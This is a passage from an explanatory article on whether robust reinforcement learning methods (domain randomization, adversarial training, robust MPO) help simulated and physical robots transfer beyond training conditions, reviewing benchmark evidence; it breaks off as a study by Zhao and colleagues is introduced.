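# Does robust reinforcement learning transfer better? Evidence from benchmarks and robots

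## What robust training promises and how transfer is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it for tasks such as making robots walk, grasp and balance. They do most of the training in simulators, where a robot can fall repeatedly without breaking. The physical robot never exactly matches the simulated one. For example, its joints may have more friction, its battery may be heavier, and its motors may respond a few milliseconds later. These differences, and the loss of performance they cause, are called the sim-to-real gap.

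Robust reinforcement learning is a family of methods for reducing that loss by training for a set of environments instead of one. Engineers hope that the trained policy will still perform well when deployment differs from training. A short proof supports this hope when the deployment environment is in the set, but only experiments can test it when the environment is outside the set.

### From one environment to a set of them

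The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by its states, actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and a table of transition probabilities *P*, which gives the chance of each next state for every current state and action. For a walking robot, the state might include joint angles and velocities, the action sets motor torques, and the reward grows with forward speed. The model represents friction, mass and gravity through *P*, so making the floor more slippery changes *P*.

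A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, from what the robot has observed. Its return in an environment *P* is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Experimenters with simulated robots often report the plain sum of rewards over an episode instead, typically of up to 1,000 steps.

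Standard reinforcement learning maximizes return in a single environment, the nominal model *P*⁰, which is usually a simulator with its default settings:

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi,P^{0})$$

This formula counts only reward earned in the simulator, so two policies that earn the same reward there score equally, even if one of them would fall on a wet tile.

Robust reinforcement learning in the strict sense replaces the nominal model with an uncertainty set 𝒫, the collection of environments that deployment may bring:

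$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi,P)$$

The inner part of the formula gives each policy's lowest return across the environments in the set, and the outer part selects the policy whose lowest return is highest. Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the environment. The adversary is a mathematical device, and using it doesn't assume that the robot's real environment is hostile.

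A milder objective takes the average over a distribution 𝒟 of environments, most often a uniform draw from chosen ranges of simulator settings:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\; R(\pi,P)$$

People often call this robust training too, but it does not optimize worst-case performance, as Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust methods.

Memory matters more with a set of environments than with a single one, as a small example from Grand-Clément illustrates. A robot has two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one. The set contains two environments, which differ in which action is the good one. Without memory, the robot's best worst-case policy is to toss a coin at every visit. With memory, it can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and choose correctly from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the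 worst-case return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it.

### Three ways to train

Domain randomization trains a policy to perform well on average across varied simulator settings. At the start of each training episode, a program draws new values for selected settings and holds them until the episode ends. The learning algorithm can stay the same. For a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of 17 robust methods, varied contact friction between 0.2 and 1.1, link masses between 0.7 and 1.3 times their default, and the delay before an action took effect between 20 and 60 milliseconds. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this wide variation is meant to make it more likely that real conditions will be close to some seen in training. The weakness is that a policy can fail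 in one draw out of fifty and lose very little of its average training score.

Adversarial training looks for the worst case by training a second learner whose reward is the negative of the policy's return. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the best-known version, this opponent applies forces to the simulated body, for instance to the foot of a hopping robot. In other versions it alters the policy's actions or observations. Its interference must be bounded, because no policy can withstand an arbitrarily strong push. The two learners usually update in turn, which concentrates training on whatever the policy currently does badly. Zouitine and colleagues identify two ways the result can miss the strict worst-case objective. First, gradient steps can settle at a point that does not solve the game between the two learners. Second, the opponent can choose a new disturbance at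 every time step, whereas a heavy payload or a slippery floor stays the same for the whole run. Outside an idealized class of uncertainty sets, training against one kind of disturbance may not give the best policy for the other.

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning defines its uncertainty set by distance. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, start with a nominal transition distribution for each state and action and include every distribution within a distance σ of it. If the distance is total variation, σ = 0.1 lets up to a tenth of the probability move from good next states to bad ones. The learner then estimates each action's value using the least favourable distribution in the set. This approach is attractive because engineers don't have to list the physical causes of variation in advance.

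However, the ball does not match the way physical parameters change the transitions. Friction is a single number that affects every state together, whereas the ball allows a separate worst case for each state and action, a combination that may not match any real floor. Theorists call this independence rectangularity and accept it largely because, as Grand-Clément shows, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard for general sets. The ball can also exclude realistic changes. In a simulator without randomness, a slightly heavier leg moves the next state to a slightly different point. The total variation distance between two different certain outcomes is 1, the largest possible, so any ball with a smaller radius excludes even this small change.

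### The floor and its condition

The worst-case return of the best robust policy, *z*\*, is its lowest return over all environments in the set. If the real environment belongs to the set, the policy therefore earns at least *z*\* there. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) gives the guarantee in this form, for any admissible transition probabilities. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the robust value is also a lower bound on the true value, assuming the true model lies within a known distance of the estimated one.

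Engineers who build the set from random data cannot be sure that it contains the real environment. Grand-Clément leaves a probabilistic version of the guarantee for this case as an exercise for the reader. The policy reaches its floor with at least the probability that the set contains the real environment, so a set with 95 percent coverage gives a floor that holds at least 95 percent of the time.

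The guarantee holds only if the real environment belongs to the set. For an environment outside it, the inequality gives no bound on performance, not even a lower or gradually declining one. Enlarging the set makes it more likely to include the real environment, but can only lower the guaranteed minimum or leave it unchanged, because the worst case then covers more environments. The guarantee also applies only to the robust policy. A standard policy may well earn more in the same real environment, even if that environment is in the set.

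The theorem also applies to an exact solution, while robot controllers are neural networks that solve the problem approximately. A trained network has its own worst-case return, but experimenters can only estimate it by testing the network in many environments. Domain randomization maximizes the average return, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the lowest return.

### Inside the range, beyond it, or of another kind

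A test condition can relate to training in three ways. A shift inside the assumed range stays within the uncertainty set or randomization range used in training. A shift beyond the assumed range changes a quantity that training varied, but by more than training allowed for. A shift of another kind changes something that training held fixed, such as delay when only mass varied. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) makes a coarser distinction between interpolation to environments similar to those in training and extrapolation to different ones.

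In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues tested a humanoid at a friction of 0.1, at 1.5 times the default link mass and at a delay of 80 milliseconds, all beyond the ranges given above. The same 80 milliseconds would be a different kind of shift for a policy trained at one fixed delay, because its training never varied the delay. The label for a shift therefore depends on both the training and the test, and a benchmark that runs many methods through the same conditions may be testing them on different kinds of shift.

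A test can fall outside the set of training conditions even when each of its values appeared in training. The survey of zero-shot generalisation gives the example of a policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing the policy with both at 0.5 is what the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. The guaranteed performance floor does not apply to this test because the pair lies outside the set.

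The survey also rates interpolation along an ordered quantity such as friction as likely the easiest case, and extrapolation as harder. In the survey's view, there is no reason to expect a standard method to behave correctly at values it has never encountered, so prior knowledge, assumptions about the variation or adaptation during deployment would be needed.

Tests on physical robots usually mix the relations. A real floor may lie well inside the friction range while the motors add a delay that the simulator lacked, and a single score for the run covers both. From hardware logs, Chen and colleagues found an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and a command noise of 0.020 radians on a real robot, and placed both at the second of the four severity levels in their simulated test. Without such measurements, we can only guess whether a hardware trial tested the promise or went outside it.

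### An example with two gaits

Delay is a good test case because it affects a robot differently from a change in mass or friction. Chen and colleagues note that with a balancing gait, a late action causes a fall, not just a slower walk. Suppose an engineer trains a legged robot in a simulator that varies floor friction but has no delay, and the robot has only two possible gaits. The payoffs in this example are invented.

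| | Nominal floor | Lowest friction in the set | Unmodelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Slow gait | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the returns at intermediate frictions fall between those in the first two columns. Standard training selects the fast gait, which earns 10 in the nominal model against 7 for the slow one. Robust training selects the slow gait because its lowest return over the set is 6, against 2 for the fast gait. The slow gait earns 3 less on the nominal floor in exchange for 4 more on the slippery one.

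Under the delay it loses 2. The slow gait earns only 3 there, half its floor of 6. This contradicts no theorem, because the delay was never in the set. Perhaps the slow gait stays upright by constant small corrections, which now come too late. Nothing in robust training favored a gait that tolerates delay.

With the delay in the set, training would still choose the slow gait, because its minimum would be 3 and the fast gait's would be 2. The guaranteed minimum would drop from 6 to 3 and would now hold under the delay, but the robot would still earn 2 less under the delay than it would with the fast gait.

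Domain randomization could favor either gait, depending on how often training draws each floor. If it draws the nominal floor and the most slippery floor equally often, the fast gait averages 6 and the slow gait 6.5. If the nominal floor makes up more than four-sevenths of draws, the fast gait has the higher average.

### What a fair test holds fixed

A robust policy that outscores a standard one may owe its lead to something other than robust training. The most common confounder is the base algorithm, the standard method on which a robust method is built. Three widely used base algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, differ considerably, so if a robust variant of SAC beats plain PPO, the lead may come from SAC. A cleaner measure is the base-relative gain, which is the robust method's score minus its own base algorithm's score under the same test conditions. Zouitine and colleagues avoided this problem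 by building all five of their methods on TD3, with the same network architecture and five million training steps each.

Training budgets are harder to equalize. Chen and colleagues gave SAC-based methods one million steps in the simulator and most PPO-based methods two million, since PPO learns less from each step. For ATLA, which trains a policy against an opponent that distorts its observations, they kept the official configuration of about five million steps. ATLA was therefore run as its inventors ran it, but any lead it has over PPO reflects two and a half times as much experience as well as training against the opponent.

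Uneven tuning can also make a comparison unfair, and it is harder to notice. Robust methods have extra settings, such as the size of the uncertainty set or the strength of the opponent, that experimenters can tune for a better score. If an experimenter tries twenty values of these settings but leaves the standard algorithm at its defaults, the result partly reflects the extra tuning. Random seeds matter too, because two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different scores. Zouitine and colleagues averaged over ten seeds, but on one humanoid task the scores still varied too much for a reliable comparison.

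Researchers should also avoid using the test conditions to train the policy, choose settings or pick which saved version to use. By default, Chen and colleagues trained on the nominal task, froze the final policy and then introduced the shifts, with five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. Some methods are exceptions because they are designed to perturb the simulator during training. In the humanoid tests, too, some policies had trained inside a randomization range and others only on the nominal task.

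Results from tests inside the training range have to be interpreted differently. Zouitine and colleagues evaluated methods on an even grid over the uncertainty set. The robust methods had access to this set during training, while plain TD3 trained only in the reference environment. This is a proper test of what robust training promises, but a robust method that beats TD3 may have benefited simply from training in varied environments. Domain randomization serves as the control because it draws on the same set but has a different objective. Only better worst-case performance than domain randomization is evidence for worst-case training itself.

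Experimenters also choose which score to report. A worst-case score is the lowest return over the test conditions, and an average score is the mean. The two can rank methods differently. In the results of Zouitine and colleagues, RARL beat TD3 on the worst case but scored lower on the average. The average depends on how many mild and severe conditions the experimenter includes, while the worst-case score depends on whether the tests include the worst condition. Testing only the extremes of each range may miss that condition and make the policy look safer than it is, because the worst environment can lie in the interior of the set, as another of Grand-Clément's exercises shows.

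Some researchers report the drop from training to test performance instead. The survey of zero-shot generalisation accepts this only as a supplement, since a policy that acts at random scores equally badly everywhere and shows no drop. In the gait example, the slow gait's score falls from 7 to 3 under the delay and the fast gait's from 10 to 5, so the slow gait has the smaller drop but still earns less.

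## Early positive results: force adversaries and robust policy optimization, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, three research groups reported that robust training helped simulated robots cope with changes to their bodies and the floor. Each group measured its gains against the base algorithm its method was built on. None tested a physical robot. Most of their robots are standard models in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two and move only in a vertical plane, and Ant has four.

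### Training against pushes

RARL treats an error in the simulator as an extra force on the robot. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference acts like a force opposing the foot's motion. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that engineers cannot list every parameter that might differ at deployment, and hoped that training a policy to withstand the worst forces would make such a list unnecessary.

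At every time step, the policy and its opponent both observe the robot's state. The policy chooses motor actions μ(*s*), the opponent chooses forces ν(*s*) at fixed points on the body, and the simulator applies both. The policy then receives the reward *r* and the opponent receives −*r*, which makes this a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r\big(s_t,\mu(s_t),\nu(s_t)\big)\right]$$

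Each training cycle first freezes the opponent and updates the policy a set number of times with TRPO, a standard algorithm. It then freezes the policy and updates the opponent in the same way. Pinto and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times on most tasks. The opponent has to keep learning because the policy could otherwise learn tricks that work only against one fixed pattern of pushes.

A higher bound on the adversary's force makes training more pessimistic by concentrating it on worse outcomes. With a bound of zero, RARL reduces to standard RL.

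### What Pinto and colleagues measured

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds and first tested them without changing the environment. The best RARL policy outscored the best TRPO policy on HalfCheetah (5,444 to 5,093), Walker2d (5,854 to 5,418) and Ant (5,482 to 5,299). It was about 1 percent behind on Hopper and on a swimming robot.

These leads are odd in theory, because standard training maximizes return in the nominal model and an exact robust solution could at best match it there. TRPO evidently did not reach the maximum, and the adversary's pushes helped training find better gaits. Some of RARL's advantage under changed conditions may therefore come from a better gait to begin with rather than from robustness.

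In another test, the experimenters froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it. RARL policies held up better than TRPO policies. The RARL policies had trained against similar opponents, so this shift was within the range their training assumed.

The tests that matter most for transfer changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction, both of which were fixed during training. HalfCheetah trained with a torso of 6.36 kilograms and was tested with torsos from about 3 to 8 kilograms. The inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, trained at 4.89 kilograms and was tested at up to about 250. Hopper and Walker2d both trained at 3.53 kilograms and were tested at up to about 5. RARL's average reward fell less than TRPO's as mass or friction moved away from the training value. Other tests varied torso mass and friction together, with friction from 0.2 to at least 0.65 for HalfCheetah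 and from 0.7 to at least 1.15 for Hopper. RARL scored higher than TRPO for most combinations. The paper plots these results as curves and heatmaps and tabulates only the scores without a shift, so the size of RARL's advantage is hard to state exactly.

### How far a push can imitate a heavier body

By the definitions used here, this is a positive result on a shift of another kind: training varied forces, and the tests varied body parameters. Whether the two are really so different depends on some simple mechanics. Suppose a body part of mass *m* has acceleration *a* under gravity *g* and a force *F* from the rest of the robot. Adding a mass Δ*m* gives

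$$(m+\Delta m)\,a = F+(m+\Delta m)\,g \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\,a = F+m\,g+\Delta m\,(g-a)$$

The extra mass therefore acts like an extra force Δ*m*(*g* − *a*) on that body part. For a HalfCheetah torso of 8 kilograms instead of 6.36, this force is about 16 newtons when the robot stands still, and more when it pushes off the ground. If the opponent can apply such a force at the right place, the uncertainty set effectively includes the heavier torso.

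On HalfCheetah, the opponent pushed the torso and both feet, so it could approximate the force of a heavier torso. It could not match that force exactly, because the robot's acceleration also depends on the policy's current action, which the opponent doesn't see. On Hopper and Walker2d, the opponent pushed only the feet. A downward push on a planted foot goes into the floor and doesn't load the knee, whereas a heavier torso would. These two robots' gains under changed mass more likely came from a generally steadier gait than from practice with anything like a heavy load.

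Friction is easier for an adversary to imitate because it acts at the foot. Pinto and colleagues found that Hopper's adversary learned to push against gravity while the foot was on the ground, which reduced friction. The policy in effect trained on a slippery floor, although the friction coefficient never changed.

### Later doubts about a single opponent

Solving the game exactly would protect the policy against every opponent within the bound, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes this as typically difficult with deep networks.

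In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train policies against one opponent each, then tested them against opponents from other training runs. The policies did well against their own opponents and very badly against the others, even though all the opponents were of the same type and strength. A policy that fails this test has no useful lower bound on its performance, even within the range of disturbances it was assumed to face. They illustrate the problem with a robot walking east in a wind that an opponent controls. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may become unstable when the wind stops.

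The next tests varied torso mass and friction. Compared with plain PPO, training against one opponent changed the average score over a grid of values by about 1 percent or less on HalfCheetah and Ant, and lowered it by 7 percent on Hopper. On eight harder tests, which gave different friction to different body parts, it nearly doubled Hopper's score, from 472 to 913, and added 10 percent on Ant and 1 percent on HalfCheetah. Training against three opponents, with one chosen at random for each episode, worked better. It raised Hopper's score from plain PPO's 1,182 to 2,039 on the grid, and from 472 to 1,598 on the harder tests.

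This weakens the case for RARL without quite contradicting it. The adversaries that Vinitsky and colleagues trained disturbed the robot's own motor actions, which cannot represent large changes in mass or friction. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues did better because they chose by hand where the forces would act. If so, some of RARL's success came from engineering knowledge of the robot, although the method was supposed to reduce the need to anticipate what would change. Later comparisons by other groups are also relevant to RARL, including the mixed scores in *RRLS* and the 2026 tests of 17 robust methods in *RobustRLlib*.

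### Robust MPO: the worst of three simulators

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, took a more direct approach and chose the changes to the environment in advance. They started from MPO, an algorithm developed at DeepMind, where they worked. MPO trains a network, *Q*, to estimate the future return of each action, and uses these estimates to improve the policy. The training target for *Q* is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

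Robust MPO changes only this target. The robot acts in the nominal simulator throughout training. For each state and action, the program also computes where the robot would have ended up in each of three simulators, which differ, for instance, in the length of a pole. It then uses the lowest of the three values:

$$y_{\text{robust}} = r+\gamma\,\min_{i\in\{1,2,3\}} Q(s'_i,a'_i) \qquad\quad y_{\text{soft}} = r+\frac{\gamma}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} Q(s'_i,a'_i)$$

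Here *s*′ᵢ is the next state in simulator *i* and *a*′ᵢ is the policy's action there. The second formula is the "soft-robust" variant, which Mankowitz and colleagues introduced as a less conservative alternative. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next states are worth 100 in the nominal simulator and 90 and 60 in the others, then the standard target is 100, the soft-robust target is about 83.5 and the robust target is 60.4. The robust learner therefore assigns a low value to an action that would work badly with a long pole, even if it works well with the nominal one.

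Because this set is rectangular, the worst case can be a long pole at one moment and a short one at the next. This makes the target more pessimistic than is warranted for any real pole.

### Held-out bodies and a simulated hand

The main experiments covered nine tasks. Mankowitz and colleagues trained each agent for 30,000 episodes, repeated each experiment five times, and tested on three values not used in training. They also trained a simulated Shadow hand, a dexterous robot hand with 20 action dimensions, to turn a cube to a given orientation. The table gives the values for some of the tasks.

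| Task and changed quantity | Values in training | Values in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole balance, pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cartpole swing-up, pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Pendulum swing-up, ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Walker, thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Cheetah, torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
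| Shadow hand, half the cube's width (m) | 0.025, 0.022, 0.020 | 0.021, 0.018, 0.015 |

Across the nine main tasks, 24 of the 27 test values lie beyond the range used in training, and the other three lie between trained values. For example, the walker was tested with thighs 40 to 60 percent longer than the longest in training.

Robust MPO scored higher than standard MPO on all nine tasks. On the walking task, the robust agent learned to drag one leg, while the standard agent walked with a regular gait. On the Shadow hand, after 6,000 training episodes, the robust agent also did better, most clearly with the smaller cubes.

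The soft-robust variant beat standard MPO on every task except Cheetah, and never beat the full worst-case version. The exception may be due to the torso lengths listed in the table. Mankowitz and colleagues always used the smallest trained value as the nominal model, which for Cheetah is a torso of 0.4 meters. The other two training torsos were longer than this, while all the test torsos were shorter. Averaging over the training set would therefore have pulled the agent away from the test conditions, whereas the standard agent trained only on the torso closest to them. The worst-case version still performed best, which is harder to explain by the similarity between training and test conditions.

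### As the perturbations grew

In a finer series of tests, Mankowitz and colleagues started at the nominal model and increased the change step by step. The soft-robust agent was best at first, then declined relative to the robust agent as the changes grew. Both remained competitive with standard MPO in the nominal model. The series included little testing outside the training range. The cartpole's test poles, from 0.5 to 1.9 meters, all lay within that range, and the pendulum exceeded its range only at the last step.

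Experiments that varied the uncertainty set show more clearly how its limits affect performance. For the pendulum, the test values stayed at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 while the largest trained value increased from 1.2 to 1.3 and then to 2.0. Scores rose as the training set approached the test values and then enclosed them. For the cartpole, tested at lengths between 2.0 and 2.3 meters, the robust agents were close to optimal when the largest trained pole was near those lengths. When the largest trained pole was 3.5 meters, their scores dropped but stayed above those of standard MPO. A set that is much too wide evidently lowers scores, as the theory predicts.

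The choice of nominal model also favored the robust agents. The nominal value was at one end of the training range, and on most tasks the test values were beyond the other end, so standard MPO trained on the value in the set farthest from the tests. When the experimenters used the middle or largest value as the nominal one, the robust agent's advantage on the cartpole nearly disappeared. On the pendulum, the robust agent still clearly outperformed standard MPO when the middle value was nominal.

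Other checks support the method. Tripling the standard agent's training episodes did not help it. Adding the worst-case target to a different base algorithm, SVG, gave similar gains on the cartpole and the pendulum. Domain randomization over the same three simulators did clearly worse than robust MPO on both tasks. On the pendulum, it did not outperform robust MPO even with 100 randomized settings. This comparison is direct evidence for the worst-case objective, but it covers only two small tasks.

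The method needs simulators that can replay any state with a different body. As a substitute, Mankowitz and colleagues trained predictive models on recorded data from different pole lengths and ball masses. With only 100 data points, the models were too inaccurate to be useful. With more data, agents trained with them matched robust MPO and at some sizes beat it, perhaps because small errors in the models added further variety.

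### When nobody can specify the change

Robust MPO assumes that the engineer knows what may change, but not by how much. Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021). They wanted policies that could withstand realistic changes that training cannot simulate, without adapting after deployment.

The method changes how SAC computes the value of the next state, as robust MPO does for MPO. Before SAC computes that value, an adversary shifts the state by at most ε in a harmful direction. Each adversary is a linear function, and training uses two, picking one at random for each episode, an idea borrowed from Vinitsky and colleagues. The uncertainty set includes every small displacement of the next state, whatever its physical cause, so unlike a total variation ball, it suits deterministic simulators.

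The displacements are very small, however. Stanton and colleagues set ε to *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.007, with each state variable scaled by its typical spread. Doubling a robot's mass probably moves the next state further than that, so the formal guarantee is unlikely to cover the tests.

Those tests multiplied all body masses, or all friction coefficients, by a constant, with ten seeds on each of five robots. As in the RARL experiments, these changes differed in kind from the disturbances used in training. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the adversarial version of SAC earned high returns over a wider range of masses and frictions than plain SAC, with little loss on the unchanged task. It did not improve on plain SAC on HalfCheetah or a simulated humanoid.

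Stanton and colleagues trace the two failures to ε, which they kept the same for all tasks. One remedy they propose is to use the largest ε that doesn't noticeably lower the score on the unchanged task, a score engineers can observe during training. On HalfCheetah and the humanoid, this rule produces a policy much like plain SAC's, so it prevents the method from doing harm but doesn't make those robots more robust.

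In a short workshop paper, Stanton and colleagues spent the same amount of computation on tuning each method and, as a control, replaced the opponent with random noise to see whether any disturbance would help. The linear opponents gave more consistent gains than noise. They also beat an opponent that used the gradient of *Q* to push in the direction where the estimated value falls fastest. Stanton and colleagues suspect that this direction often reflects errors in the value estimate rather than real dangers to the robot.

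## Studies in which standard algorithms matched robust ones

The inventors of robust methods measured most of the gains reported so far. Researchers who tested other people's methods often found smaller advantages, and sometimes none. The most direct comparison is *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), in which Glossop, Panerati and colleagues trained standard and robust algorithms on the same simulated robots and then disturbed the robots in fifteen ways. They concluded that the standard algorithms performed about as well as the robust ones.

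### Fifteen disturbances on a cart-pole

The main experiments used a cart that moves along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. Glossop and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, with RARL and with RAP, Vinitsky and colleagues' method of training against several opponents. None of the four was trained on the test disturbances, although RARL's opponent pushed the pole and RAP's opponents interfered with the motor commands during training.

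The experimenters disturbed the dynamics with a tap on the top of the pole, the action with an extra force on the cart, and the observation with an error added to the measured positions and velocities. For each, they tried white noise, a sustained step, an impulse lasting two time steps, a sawtooth wave and a triangle wave. They raised the strength from a level most agents could handle to one at which all failed.

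No method did best in every test. White noise on the dynamics hurt all four methods about equally. RAP did best with white noise on the actions, and PPO did best with strong noise on the observations. PPO also coped best with a sustained push on the cart, with a nearly ideal score up to 5 newtons. In replays, RARL and RAP failed more often than PPO and SAC under the sawtooth wave on the actions. Sawtooth and triangle errors in the observations quickly made every method fail.

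In an earlier write-up of the cart-pole tests, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) explains a flaw in the score. The score divides the return by the length of the episode, so an agent that drops the pole quickly can outscore one that struggles but keeps it up longer. SAC sometimes benefited from this. The winner also differs between the two write-ups in some cases. For sustained taps on the pole, PPO is ahead in the earlier one and RARL in the later one. The margins are too small to support a ranking, though they are consistent with roughly equal performance.

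The main results appear as plots, but a supplement gives exact root-mean-square errors, which measure distance from the goal state, so lower is better. In the table, "strength" is the scale of the opponent's disturbances during training.

| Cart-pole test | PPO | RAP, strength 0.1 | RARL, strength 0.01 | RARL, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Strong action noise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
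| Taps of up to 1 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 8.1 |
| Taps of up to 3 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 | 11.5 |
| Lengths and masses × 1.5 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 17.9 | 5.8 |

PPO and RAP are nearly equal in every row. Both balance the pole almost perfectly under action noise, so that test is too easy to show a difference between them, and both fail badly under taps and changed bodies.

With a strong opponent, RARL had less than half of PPO's error under taps, which its training had included. When the lengths and masses changed, a different kind of shift from the taps, its error was a third of PPO's. But its error was much larger than PPO's when nothing disturbed the pole. Results did not change smoothly with the opponent's strength, and at a strength of 0.1, RARL did worse than PPO on every test. Glossop and colleagues report no spread across training runs for these figures.

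### Domain randomization on the same cart-pole

Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO with randomly drawn pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses. The default pole length was 0.5, and they used a narrow range (0.3 to 0.7), a medium range (0.1 to 1.0) and a wide range (0.1 to 3.0). They varied the two masses similarly.

| Cart-pole test | Plain PPO | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
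| No disturbance | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Lengths and masses × 1.5 | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Lengths and masses × 8 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.06 | 3.64 |
| Observation and action noise | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.58 | 9.99 | 2.35 | 1.51 |

A pole 1.5 times the default length has a length of 0.75, just outside the narrow training range but inside the other two. The error fell from 11.38 to 0.33 when the training range included this length. At eight times the default values, the test was outside all three ranges, and the error was large even with the widest range.

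The last row is more surprising because wide randomization cut the error from 20.58 to 1.51, even though taps are a different kind of shift and none of these policies had practiced against them. The finding that standard algorithms match robust ones therefore does not extend to domain randomization on this task.

Plain PPO came closer to matching the robust methods on the harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle with a half-meter radius. Randomized PPO never became as accurate as plain PPO in training, and it had no clear advantage under most disturbances. RARL and RAP each beat plain PPO under the type of disturbance they had trained against, but otherwise performed much like it.

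The supplement also includes WCPG, which maximizes the average of the worst returns instead of the average of all returns. With lengths and masses 1.5 times their defaults, WCPG's cart-pole error was between 5.7 and 10.3, compared with 17.7 for PPO. But WCPG builds on SAC, and its error was 6.9 at the setting that Glossop and colleagues treat as maximizing the average of all returns. Most of its advantage over PPO therefore probably came from SAC rather than from optimizing for the worst returns.

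### Interpolation and extrapolation on six tasks

Packer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion four years earlier in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They made three versions of each of six simulated tasks. The default version fixes the physical parameters, the random version draws them from ranges around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from outside those ranges. In HalfCheetah, for example, friction is 0.8 in the default version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version.

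The study counted successes, such as walking 20 meters, instead of measuring reward. The interpolation score is the success rate after training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the success rates in three cases: training on the default version and testing on the random one, training on the default and testing on the extreme, and training on the random and testing on the extreme.

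The standard algorithms were PPO and A2C, another common policy-learning method. EPOpt, a robust method, plays 100 episodes in randomly drawn environments and learns only from the worst tenth. RL² uses a network with memory that also receives past actions and rewards, so the policy can adapt to its current environment. The table shows average success rates in percent. All results except those for RL² are from networks without memory.

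| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt built on A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt built on PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² built on A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² built on PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms generalized better than specialized ones. However, a plain algorithm trained on the random version is doing domain randomization. The interpolation scores of 77 and 71 therefore show that randomization works well inside its range, but they are not evidence about standard RL trained in a single nominal model. Two of the three extrapolation tests do train on a single environment, but EPOpt then has no range of environments from which to select the hard ones.

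EPOpt built on PPO scored 15 points higher than plain PPO in interpolation and 11 points higher in extrapolation, while EPOpt built on A2C scored more than 60 points lower than plain A2C in both. The losses are weak evidence about transfer, since EPOpt built on A2C never learned most of the default tasks. Part of the gain over PPO came from Pendulum, where plain PPO had no success in the default version, so EPOpt's lead there partly reflects having learned the task at all. Without Pendulum, EPOpt's average gain over PPO falls to about 8 points in interpolation and 2 in extrapolation. The gain was still substantial on Hopper, where success rose from 40 to 81 percent in interpolation and from 10 to 21 percent in extrapolation.

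### Smaller networks and more random policies

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared adversarial training with much simpler changes to PPO. They used five MuJoCo tasks and four types of test: noise in observations, noise in actions, physical parameters that fluctuate during an episode, and physical parameters that change once and stay fixed. This gives 20 comparisons, each averaged over 12 training runs.

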